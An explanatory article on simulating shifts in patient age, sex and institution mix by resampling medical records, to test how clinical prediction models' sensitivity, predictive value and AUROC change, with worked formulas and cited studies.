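# Simulating patient population shifts by resampling: testing clinical AI by sex, age and institution

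## Why researchers simulate changes in the patient population

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's images or records to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will have a particular outcome. Developers measure how well a model works on one group of patients. Hospitals then use it on other groups, which may be older, include more men or come from a different kind of institution. To find out beforehand how these differences affect the model's performance, researchers simulate them by drawing a new sample, with a different mix of patients, from records they already hold and running the model on it.

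A clinical model may perform worse on patients who differ from those it was trained on. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network trained on chest X-rays of inpatients at one Boston hospital on X-rays of outpatients from the city's veterans' health service. The veterans were older, with people aged 50 or under accounting for 9.4% of their imaging studies, compared with 22.7% of the hospital's. Men made up 93% of the veterans and 52% of the hospital's patients. The network's performance showed no statistically clear change on 12 of the 14 findings it looks for, but fell on the other two. On one of those, a widening of the central part of the chest, it did little better than chance among the veterans. The comparison does not show whether age contributed to these declines.

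### What a model puts out, and how to score it

A model of this kind takes an image or measurements from a patient's record and outputs a number. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Most of them give a continuous score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The user picks a threshold and treats every score above it as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people for further tests.

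Five measures recur in this field. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the disease.

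Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, report screening 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis with portable X-ray machines and a commercial program that reads the images. They estimated an AUROC of 0.92 and, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. The program's score ranks people but is not a probability, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% risk. People who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum for testing, so to estimate sensitivity the researchers assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity would drop to 65.6%.

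No single performance measure is enough, because a change in the patient population can alter one measure and leave another unchanged. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) reports results for a public X-ray model that looks for an enlarged heart. Its AUROC was nearly the same in patients aged 40 or under (0.912) and in older patients (0.907). But at a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity was higher in the younger group and its positive predictive value was higher in the older group. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed these differences.

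### Population shift and its neighbours

A population shift is a difference in make-up between the patients on whom a hospital uses a model and the patients on whom its developers built or validated it. Other things can also change between hospitals or from year to year, and these changes need different names. The usual vocabulary comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), in which Z is the patient's true anatomy, X is the image and Y is the diagnosis or other label that the model should predict.

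In one classification, a population shift is a difference only in patients' intrinsic characteristics, such as age, sex, diet or genetics, and therefore in the distribution of anatomies, P(Z). In a prevalence shift, the proportion of patients who have the disease, P(Y), changes. In an acquisition shift, a different scanner or protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy, which changes P(X | Z). The disease may also affect the body differently, which changes P(Z | Y), or the people who label the images may apply different rules to the same image, which changes P(Y | X).

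In theory, a pure population shift is the mildest of these. Castro and colleagues argue that when the label is derived from the image, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, a model fitted to one population remains valid in another. They add that the model must not be too simple for the task and that its training data must have included patients of the new kind. An acquisition shift can do harm even when the patients stay the same. In one evaluation of a breast-screening system, a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the rate at which women were called back, although the AI model had not changed.

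In practice, a change in patients' ages usually comes with other changes. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, trained on research scans of mostly older patients and then used in ordinary clinics. Because the clinic patients differ in age, their brains differ in size and appearance, and the various tumour types occur in different proportions. The clinics also have weaker scanners, which adds an acquisition shift.

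The Ugandan data contain a real example, although the prevalence of tuberculosis there hardly differed with age. The programme found the disease in 0.7% of people under 40 and 0.8% of people aged 40 and over. But 26.0% of the older group had an X-ray score of 0.1 or more, against 9.0% of the younger. Sung and colleagues attribute this to other lung conditions, including old, undiagnosed tuberculosis. Among people who scored 0.5 or more and had a valid sputum test, 170 of 750 under 40 had tuberculosis (22.7%), against 157 of 1,880 aged 40 and over (8.4%). If a clinic's patients became older, its positive predictive value would therefore fall, even with the same X-ray machine, the same software and nearly the same prevalence of tuberculosis. In South Africa, Qin and colleagues similarly found that eleven of the twelve products did better at ages 15 to 34 than at 55 and over, and *Accuracy of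 computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, an analysis of a Kenyan survey, reports lower specificity in older people.

The way an X-ray is taken can also depend on the patient. Staff normally X-ray a standing patient from back to front, but X-ray immobile or critically ill patients from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and found that the odds of a recorded consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high on front-to-back images, after adjusting for age and sex. This is partly due to optics and partly because sicker people get this kind of image, but the data could not separate the two effects. A hospital that starts to admit frailer patients would presumably see both effects at once.

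Telling these shifts apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a simple recalibration of a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed. Methods that correct for scanner differences fail when the prevalence has changed. Yet a change in scanner and a change in prevalence can look much alike in the model's outputs.

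### Why not wait for a real shift?

A hospital's patient population rarely changes greatly at an identifiable time, and when it does, several things change at once. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-known case. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied it in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung findings spread quickly, while public health rules kept many patients with other diseases away. Researchers who want to separate the new disease's effect on a model from the effect of the missing patients have only this one episode to study.

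The Boston comparison also depends on the software that extracted the "true" diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. AUROC for a widened central chest fell from 0.727 in the hospital's test patients to 0.519 in the veterans, and for support devices from 0.876 to 0.793. But when Chandrashekar and colleagues replaced one such program with its successor, the number of veterans' studies marked with a widened central chest dropped from 33,970 to 7,466, and the network's AUROC on that finding rose to 0.600. For an enlarged heart, the swap raised AUROC among the veterans from 0.753 to 0.862, a larger change than the drop from 0.793 to 0.753 between the two populations. The hospital's test set was also small, at 293 patients, so a real loss could go unconfirmed. For example, AUROC for fractures fell from 0.714 to 0.619, but the difference was not statistically significant.

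Nobody knows in advance how large a real shift in the patient population will be. If a monitoring system raises no alert, the shift may have been too small to matter, or the system may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. A researcher who simulates the shift chooses its size, and so can tell these two cases apart.

Simulation also avoids the wait for diagnoses. Castro and colleagues note that images from a model's daily use arrive without confirmed labels, which makes its performance difficult or impossible to assess. Kore and colleagues explain that an outcome may take days, weeks or months to appear, and that paying experts to label images continuously costs too much. Simulations use stored records, which already have diagnoses, though these may be imperfect.

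Regulators have begun to expect manufacturers to plan for such changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. The group uses "drift" to mean a mismatch between new data and the data used to develop a model. It gives the manufacturer the main duty to monitor for drift, in proportion to the risk, with thresholds for concern set in advance and a written plan for how the model may change after release. The group would judge drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Slow demographic change, perhaps over five to ten years, may present a lower risk and need no immediate retraining as long as performance stays within the agreed limits. Simulation could help a manufacturer guess how much the patient population would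 have to age before performance reached those limits. The group considers it an open challenge to determine how much each mechanism contributed to a loss in performance.

### From split records to graded samples

An early version of the method split a database into two groups of patients. Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018), in *Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts*, used the records of intensive-care patients, each with up to 76 kinds of measurement. They trained a neural network on patients aged 60 and over and tested it on younger ones, then did the reverse. They did the same with men and women, and also trained on white patients and tested on minority patients. Across these splits, the area under the network's precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.9. The most difficult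 shifts were from older to younger patients, from men to women and from white to minority patients.

Those figures reflect a partly new task as well as a change in the patients' age or sex, because the researchers let the disease group that the network had to recognise change too. In the older group it consisted of coronary atherosclerosis, disorders of lipid metabolism and essential hypertension. For the younger group they added chronic kidney disease and secondary hypertension, because these tended to occur with the others at that age. The researchers describe the results as worst cases. The split was also total, whereas a real hospital does not replace all its older patients with younger ones.

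To represent slow changes such as an ageing population or immigration to a city, Kore and colleagues changed the patient mix gradually. They compared a source sample, which kept the hospital's original mix, with a target sample. In the target sample, they raised the share of extra patients from one category, such as men or people aged 65 and over, in steps from 5% to 50%.

Everyone in such a target sample is a real patient with an unaltered image, but other researchers change the images. *RadEdit* (2023) describes stress tests in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, edits medical scans. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) discusses SimBA, a program that deforms a template of an average brain to produce synthetic scans with a known disease effect and a known bias. SimBA gives much tighter control than resampling,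 but its artificial subgroups do not correspond to any real group of people.

Resampling test data differs from rebalancing training data. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients so that it does not perform poorly on the rarer class. This alters the model, and Castro and colleagues warn that it itself creates a prevalence shift. The simulations described here change only the mix of patients and keep the model fixed.

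Researchers use such a simulation to answer three questions: whether the model's performance changes, whether a drift detector signals a change, and whether the characteristic they chose to enrich is the cause of what they observe. A drift detector is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, usually run without diagnoses for the new patients. The answers can disagree. During the first wave of COVID-19, the AUROC in Mississauga stayed roughly level while a detector, after some delay, signalled a change. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* addresses the same problem for chest X-rays and examines what action is justified when monitoring signals disagree. The question about cause is harder than the other two, because a researcher who adds older patients to a sample also adds whatever else sets those patients apart in that hospital, including unrecorded characteristics.

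## How the shifted sample is drawn

To simulate an older or more male patient population, a researcher needs a large pool of records, some characteristics recorded for every patient, and a rule for choosing whom to draw. Kore and colleagues applied such a rule to chest X-rays from Mississauga. They started with 527,887 images and discarded those with incomplete records or reports and those not taken from the front or back. They kept only the last frontal image of each examination, and only images from the ten most-used X-ray machines, which had produced about 98% of the total. Leaving out the rarer machines removes some equipment differences that could be mistaken for differences between patients. The final pool held 239,235 images of 78,542 patients over 18, taken from January 2016 to December 2020. The researchers used a language-processing program to extract 14 findings from the radiologists'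 reports and treated these findings as the true diagnoses. They used 10,000 images from the first half of 2016 to adapt the model to the hospital and excluded those images from the rest of the work.

### The recipe

Kore and colleagues used five recorded characteristics: sex, institution (which of two hospitals took the image), admission to intensive care, age group (18–35, 35–65, or 65 and over) and patient class (inpatient or outpatient). Each value of a characteristic, such as "male" or "inpatient", is a category.

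The source sample is a stratified random sample, meaning that a researcher draws at random from each category separately so that the sample has chosen proportions, here those of the whole pool. This removes some differences that would otherwise arise by chance. If half the pool are men, for example, the proportions of men in two simple random samples of 4,000 will typically differ by about one percentage point, and in two samples of 500 by about three. Differences of that size could easily hide a small simulated shift.

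The target sample is the same size as the source sample, 4,000 images in most of the experiments. The researchers draw a fraction of it, called the enrichment fraction (ε), only from the category under study, and draw the rest exactly as they draw the source sample. In their illustration, with samples of 500 and ε = 10%, the target sample consists of 450 patients from an ordinary draw and 50 drawn only from men.

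At each step from ε = 5% to ε = 50%, Kore and colleagues repeated the draw ten times to see how much the results varied by chance. They used only unique images in each statistical test, and no patient appeared in both the source and the target sample.

### What a "10% increase" means

Kore and colleagues call their illustration a 10% increase in male patients, but the proportion of men does not rise by ten percentage points, because the ordinary part of the sample already contains men. Let p be the base share, the proportion of the source population that belongs to the category. The ordinary part makes up 1 − ε of the target sample, and a proportion p of it belongs to the category. All of the extra part does. The category's new share is therefore

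(1 − ε)p + ε = p + ε(1 − p).

If half the patients are men, ε = 10% raises their share from 50% to 55%. The rise is ε(1 − p), where p is the category's base share. It is larger for rare categories because an extra patient from a rare category usually replaces someone from outside it. The table applies the formula to four categories whose base shares Kore and colleagues report.

| Category | Base share | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 30% | ε = 50% |
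|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 10.7% | 15.4% | 34.2% | 53.0% |
| Outpatients | 19% | 23.1% | 27.1% | 43.3% | 59.5% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 59.2% | 61.3% | 69.9% | 78.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 63.9% | 65.8% | 73.4% | 81.0% |

The same enrichment ε raises a small group's share by more than a large group's. At ε = 30%, enriching patients aged 18–35 raises their share by 28 points from 6%, while enriching those aged 65 and over raises theirs by 11 points, from 62% to 73.4%. An enrichment of only 5% nearly doubles the youngest group's share, to 10.7%. The share of every other category of the same characteristic is multiplied by 1 − ε. When the oldest group rises to 73.4%, the middle group therefore falls from 32% to 22.4% and the youngest from 6% to 4.2%.

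Solving the formula for ε gives ε = (q − p)/(1 − p), the enrichment needed to reach a particular share q. Researchers can use this to compare experiments that describe their shifts differently. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* sets the target share directly, changing the proportion of women in a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from 51% to 25%, 75% or 100%. It labels the step to 75% "+24%", meaning 24 percentage points. In Kore and colleagues' terms, this step is an enrichment of 49%, near the top of their range.

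### How far apart the two samples are

The same algebra describes everything else about the patients, including their images and diagnoses. Let P be the distribution of all these things in the source population and Q their distribution in the target. The source population is a mixture of the category and everyone else:

P = p·P_category + (1 − p)·P_rest.

The target mixes an ordinary draw with a draw from the category:

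Q = (1 − ε)P + ε·P_category.

Subtracting P from both sides of the second equation gives Q − P = ε(P_category − P). Replacing the P in the bracket with the mixture from the first equation then gives

Q − P = ε(1 − p)(P_category − P_rest).

The researcher controls the factor ε(1 − p), which is the rise in the category's share, but not the other factor, which is the whole difference between patients inside and outside the category. If the men in the pool are also older, sicker or more often X-rayed in bed than the women, enriching for men brings those differences into the sample in proportion to the rise in men's share.

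The identity gives the change in any quantity that is an average over patients. Consider a hypothetical clinic where 40% of patients are 40 or over, and X-ray scores of 0.1 or more occur at the Ugandan programme's rates (26.0% at ages 40 and over, 9.0% below). With ε set at 25%, the older group's share rises by 15 points, to 55%, and the proportion of patients with such a score rises by 0.15 × 17 = 2.55 points, from 15.8% to about 18.4%. Sensitivity needs one more step because it is a ratio of two averages, the proportion of patients who are both sick and flagged divided by the proportion who are sick. AUROC cannot be calculated from the two groups' separate AUROCs alone, since it also depends on pairs in which the sick patient belongs to one group and the healthy patient to the other.

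The identity holds exactly for the simulation, but it holds for a real change in the patient population only if the new patients in each category resemble the pool's patients in that category. This assumption is called within-category stability. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption in mathematical form, letting the distribution of the chosen variables change while the distribution of all other variables, given the chosen ones, stays fixed. A hospital that gains older patients because a nursing home has opened nearby would probably violate this assumption.

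### Other ways to shift a sample

The most drastic variant replaces the whole target sample with patients from one category (ε = 100%). Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, did this with 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. Their source sample had the original mix, and their target samples contained only women, only patients of one ethnicity or only patients with other eye diseases. The size of such a shift depends on the category's share of the original data. Women made up about 60% of the data, so a sample of only women raises their share by about 40 percentage points. Latin American patients made up about 69% and patients of African descent about 8%, so their shares rose by about 31 and 92 points.

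The Vector Institute's *cyclops.monitor.clinical_applicator.ClinicalShiftApplicator*, part of the software package that Kore and colleagues used, can also remove the chosen category from the source sample. The user lists which values of a characteristic, such as sex, age or hospital type, belong in the source and which in the target. If the two lists do not overlap, Q − P is P_category − P_rest, the largest difference the characteristic allows.

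Oversampling with replacement gives intermediate shifts. Koch and colleagues sampled from the whole dataset this way, making low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to be drawn as the others. If a category's original share is p, oversampling it by a factor w raises its share to wp/(wp + 1 − p). Images of adequate quality, the lowest grade in the main dataset, made up about 40% of it. If the factor applies to these, their share rises to 77% at w = 5, 87% at w = 10 and 99% at w = 100, so most of the shift occurs at the smallest factor.

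Researchers can also remove records or replace them with synthetic ones. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) simulated shifts in 21 tabular datasets in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*. For one shift, they removed part of the most common outcome class. For another, they replaced half of the records with new ones interpolated between existing ones. Removing records creates no duplicates but leaves a smaller sample, while interpolation keeps the sample large but adds records that describe no real person.

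All these methods need categories, and age has no natural ones. When Kore and colleagues add patients aged 65 and over, the mix of ages within that group stays the same, whereas in an ageing town the very old might increase fastest. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues shift the whole age distribution smoothly in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026). They first divide the patients of two chest X-ray collections between a training pool and a test pool. They then draw from one pool with weights proportional to e^(γ(z − b)) and from the other with weights proportional to e^(−γ(z − b)), where z is the patient's age rescaled to run from 0 to 1, b is a constant, and γ sets the strength of the shift. At γ = 0 every patient has the same weight. At γ = 4 a patient of the most favoured age is about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one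 of the least favoured age, and at γ = 8 about 3,000 times.

The constant b is a reference age, which Kurian and colleagues set at the 25th percentile for the training pool and the 75th for the test pool. It doesn't affect who enters the sample, because it multiplies every weight in a pool by the same number. The signs in the formula do affect it. As printed, they give older patients more weight in training, but Kurian and colleagues describe a training set that becomes younger and a test set that becomes older. Anyone who reuses the scheme should check the direction of the shift on the ages actually drawn. The experiment also has a different purpose from Kore and colleagues'. It trains a new model on each shifted training set, so its results combine the effect of changing the training patients with that of changing the test patients.

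With the exponential weights, disease prevalence can change along with age. Quotas can instead fix several characteristics at once. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) used linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the largest set of skin images that exactly met chosen proportions of sex, age and diagnosis. In the younger-skewed set, 35% of images came from people aged 50 or under and 5% from people over 80. The older-skewed set reversed these figures. Both sets had equal numbers of men and women and of malignant and benign lesions, so a difference in results between them cannot come from sex or prevalence. These were training sets, but the same quotas could define a test sample. The quotas made the sets less realistic, since malignant lesions made up about 20% of the cleaned archive but half of every set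 drawn from it.

### Weighting and resampling estimate the same quantity

Any scheme that draws real patients at random in effect gives each one a weight proportional to their chance of entering the target sample. In Kore and colleagues' method, patients outside the category have weight 1 − ε and those inside it have weight 1 − ε + ε/p. For ages 18–35 at ε = 5%, these weights are 0.95 and 1.78, so a patient in that age range is 1.9 times as likely to enter the target sample as a patient outside it.

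A researcher could skip the draw and use the weights directly. Let y_i be 1 if the model is right about patient i and 0 if it is wrong. The weighted accuracy is

Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i,

the formula that Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, use to make a survey's respondents match a target population. Now suppose the researcher draws one patient at random, choosing patient i with probability w_i/Σw. The expected value of y for that draw is the sum of each y_i times its probability, which is the same expression. The average over any number of such draws has the same expected value. Weighting and resampling therefore estimate the same accuracy. The argument extends to other measures: for sensitivity the researcher adds up the weights of sick patients and of flagged sick patients, and for AUROC each pair of a sick and a healthy patient counts with the product of their two weights.

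Resampling adds noise, because a different draw would have given a different answer. *Limit theorems for weighted samples with applications to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* states the general result that resampling turns a weighted sample into an equally weighted one for the same distribution, and can only increase the variability of the estimate. Larger or more numerous draws reduce the added noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited pool of patients.

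Weighting is therefore the more precise method when only a model's accuracy is being estimated. Resampling is useful because it produces a batch of images that a hospital might receive, such as 500 or 4,000. A drift detector usually takes two unweighted samples, and its chance of raising an alert depends on their size.

The equivalence between resampling and reweighting also holds only while the model stays fixed. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) shows that the two methods can lead to different solutions when a network is trained in small steps on random portions of the data. It also shows that reweighting may fail to favour the best solution when the proportions in the data are far from those in the population.

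### When the pool runs short

Strong shifts towards a rare category use up its patients quickly. If the 6% share of ages 18–35 applies to images as well as patients, Kore and colleagues' pool held about 14,000 images of this group. At ε = 50%, one test needs 2,120 of them for a target sample of 4,000 and another 240 for the source sample. The pool is easily large enough for one test, but ten tests without any reuse would need 23,600 images, so some must have appeared in more than one of the ten repetitions. Overlapping samples resemble each other more than independent ones would, so the spread over the repetitions makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

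Images run short sooner when a researcher controls several characteristics at once. Kore and colleagues' five characteristics form at least 48 combinations, so a sample of 4,000 images has an average of at most about 83 per combination, and some combinations, such as young outpatients in intensive care, must be nearly empty. In Raumanns and colleagues' study, the older-skewed set had 2,348 training images and the younger-skewed set had 4,740. The scarcest combination of sex and diagnosis among people over 80 apparently limited the size of both the older-skewed set and the set with equal age groups. With training and validation images together, people over 80 account for 35% of 2,948 images in the older-skewed set and 20% of 5,160 in the set with equal age groups. Both come to about 1,032 images, or 258 for each combination of sex and diagnosis.

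Drawing with replacement never runs out, but a copy of a patient carries no new information. *Causal Machine Learning for Moderation Effects* (2024) treats the number of copies as a weight and corrects the variance accordingly. Suppose the patients' results are independent and each has variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is then σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average over n patients has variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes the two equal:

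n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

If 600 of 10,000 patients are aged 18–35 and each of these 600 is counted ten times, the weights add up to 6,000 + 9,400 = 15,400, and their squares to 60,000 + 9,400 = 69,400. The effective sample size is 15,400²/69,400, or about 3,417, which is 34% of the original size. Young patients now make up 39% of the weighted sample, but an estimate of how well the model works on them alone is no more precise than before, because they are still the same 600 people.

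Exponential weights similarly reduce the effective sample size. If ages are spread evenly over the range, the formula gives 48% of the pool at γ = 4 and 25% at γ = 8.

The formula is a rough guide. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximations behind its use in simulation methods and object that it depends only on the weights and ignores the quantity being estimated. A weighted sample that works well for one measure may work badly for another, such as one that depends on a rare disease. They also point out that every row has equal weight after resampling, so the formula returns the full number of rows even if all are copies of a single record. A researcher should therefore apply the formula to the original weights or to the number of copies of each patient.

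Van Breugel and colleagues conclude more broadly that reweighting or oversampling a sparse region of the data gives noisy estimates, especially for large shifts, which are often the ones of most interest. They generate artificial records instead, which avoids this noise but makes the estimates depend on how well the generator has learned the data.

### Drawing patients instead of images

Kore and colleagues' pool has about three images per patient. They give the sample size as 4,000 images but use numbers of patients in their illustration. They kept patients from appearing in both source and target, but one patient can still supply several images to the same sample because the rule requires only that the images be unique.

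*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) notes that images of one patient share anatomy, disease and the geometry of the X-ray. Three images of one person therefore provide less information than images of three people. If each patient supplies m images and the results for any two of them have correlation r, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent images. With three images each and a correlation of 0.5, 4,000 images provide only as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A test that treats the images as independent will report differences too often. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) avoids this problem by resampling patients together with all their images.

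The effect of drawing patients instead of individual records varies. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports confidence intervals computed both ways for a model that uses sequences of blood tests. Drawing patients instead of sequences widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.47 to 1.68, depending on the dataset. For one group of bone-marrow diseases, the 21 positive sequences came from only four patients, and the interval for an AUROC of 0.71 ran from 0.43 to 0.99. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of stroke software, only 159 of 1,260 patients had more than one scan, and the interval for sensitivity hardly changed. Sensitivity itself fell from 0.592 over all scans to 0.536 when only each patient's first scan counted, because patients with several scans had more influence on the higher figure.

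Two solutions are common. One is to keep a single image or examination per patient, which can discard much of the data. Raumanns and colleagues were left with 35,884 of 69,982 lesions after removing repeats. The other is to sample patients and include all their images. For mammography, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* combines the two by using one examination per patient and always keeping its four images together.

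A patient's sex usually stays the same from one image to the next, but patient class, age group and intensive care status can change. For example, an outpatient in March may be an inpatient in April, and may turn 65 in between. For these categories, the simplest approach, which the procedure below follows, is to pick one examination per patient at random before drawing the sample and use the category recorded for that examination.

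```
choose one examination per patient at random

for each ε in 0%, 5%, 10%, ..., 50%:
    repeat 10 times:
        source = n patients, stratified in the pool's proportions
        remaining = pool without source
        k = ε × n, rounded
        ordinary = n − k patients from remaining, drawn like source
        extra = k patients of the chosen category,
                from remaining without ordinary
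        target = ordinary + extra

        record the share of every characteristic in both samples
        run the model and the drift detector on both samples

    report the mean and spread over the 10 repetitions
```

The run at ε = 0% is a control. Both samples have the same patient mix, so a working detector should raise alerts only at its chosen false-alarm rate. Koch and colleagues included such a control, with an oversampling factor of 1.

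## What performance figures show when the patient mix changes

After drawing a shifted sample, a researcher runs the model on it and compares the scores with those from the source sample. For several common measures, the researcher could have calculated the result without drawing the shifted sample.

Take a hypothetical model that is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women. In a clinic where 90% of patients are men, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%. If 90% of patients are women, it is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.8%. The error rate doubles although the model works exactly as well for men, and for women, as it did before. In general, if group g makes up a share q_g of the patients and the model's error rate in that group is e_g,

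overall error = Σ q_g e_g.

The same formula applies to any measure that is an average over individual patients, such as accuracy or the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes these measures from those calculated from pairs of patients, such as AUROC.

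Subgroup results and the new subgroup shares are enough to calculate accuracy and the Brier score for the new patient mix, without the noise of a random draw.

Like resampling, a subgroup table assumes that the patients within each category stay similar. Accuracy within a group depends on the share of its members who are sick (the prevalence), because a model usually makes errors at different rates on sick and healthy people. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore classes accuracy as dependent on prevalence. If the women who join the clinic are more likely to be sick than those already in the records, the 20% may no longer apply to them.

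Routine monitoring can miss the effect of a changing patient mix. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed quota of male and female cases each month, chosen to match its patients. If the patient mix changes but the quota does not, the measured performance stays the same while the real performance changes. With the error rates above, the hospital would still report an error rate of 9.2% when the true rate had reached 18.8%.

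### Sensitivity and predictive value

Sensitivity concerns only patients who have the disease, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the sick. Let π_g be the prevalence in group g, s_g the model's sensitivity there and c_g its specificity. Then

overall sensitivity = Σ q_g π_g s_g / Σ q_g π_g.

Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have a disease, and the model detects it in 90% of the older patients who have it and 70% of the younger ones. If older patients make up 20% of the clinic's patients, they account for half of all cases, and overall sensitivity is 80%. If their share of patients rises to 50%, they account for four-fifths of cases, and sensitivity rises to 86%. Weighting the two sensitivities by shares of patients instead of shares of cases would give incorrect values of 74% and 80%. Overall specificity is calculated the same way, with the proportion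 without the disease, 1 − π_g, replacing the prevalence π_g, and the group's specificity c_g replacing its sensitivity s_g.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* classifies sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as independent of prevalence within a subgroup. This is reasonable if the subgroup is fairly uniform. In a mixed population, all three can change when the mix changes, even if they stay constant in every group.

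Positive predictive value weights each group by its share of the flagged patients:

overall predictive value = Σ q_g π_g s_g / Σ q_g [π_g s_g + (1 − π_g)(1 − c_g)].

Positive predictive value can change even when the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. Suppose sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 90%, and the disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones. Then 67% of flagged older patients have the disease, compared with 30% of flagged younger ones. When the older group grows from 20% to 50% of the clinic, overall predictive value rises from 41% to 53%. A hospital might mistake this for an improvement in the model, although it happens only because more of the hospital's patients have the disease.

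These calculations don't require a simulation either. For each group, the researcher needs the numbers of sick and healthy patients and how many of each the model flagged. The same four counts give the F1 score, a common machine learning measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

### AUROC depends on pairs from different groups

To account for the pairs that mix two groups, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split AUROC into a part for each combination of groups. Let a_g be group g's share of the sick patients, b_h group h's share of the healthy ones, and A_gh the probability that the model scores a random sick patient from group g above a random healthy patient from group h. Then

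overall AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h a_g b_h A_gh.

The terms with g = h contain the AUROCs that a subgroup table usually reports. The other terms compare patients across groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the four-term version for two groups.

A small example shows how much the cross-group terms can matter. Suppose a model scores healthy younger patients 0.1, sick younger patients 0.2, healthy older patients 0.5 and sick older patients 0.6. It ranks patients perfectly within each age group, so both subgroup AUROCs are 1, but it also ranks every healthy older patient above every sick younger one. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the pairs of sick and healthy patients are distributed as follows.

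| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Ranked correctly? | Share of pairs if 50% are older | Share of pairs if 90% are older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | Always | 25% | 81% |
| Younger | Younger | Always | 25% | 1% |
| Older | Younger | Always | 25% | 9% |
| Younger | Older | Never | 25% | 9% |
| **Overall AUROC** | | | **0.75** | **0.91** |

The overall AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.91 because fewer pairs now mix the two ages. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives the overall AUROC of such a model, for any number of equally sick groups, as 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ q_g². *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) also warns that inconsistent ranking between groups can lower the overall figure even when the model does well within each group.

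A change in the patient mix can reverse which of two models performs better, which can mislead a hospital choosing between them. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a case with three groups. Model A ranks cases perfectly within each group but poorly between groups, while model B has an AUROC of about 0.71 on every mix. Model A has the higher AUROC in each group separately and on every mix of two groups, where it scores at least 0.75. On an equal mix of all three, its AUROC falls to 0.67, below model B's. The researchers also found such reversals in real, non-medical data when they compared 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are, using four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method did better than another on each set separately but worse on some mixture of them.

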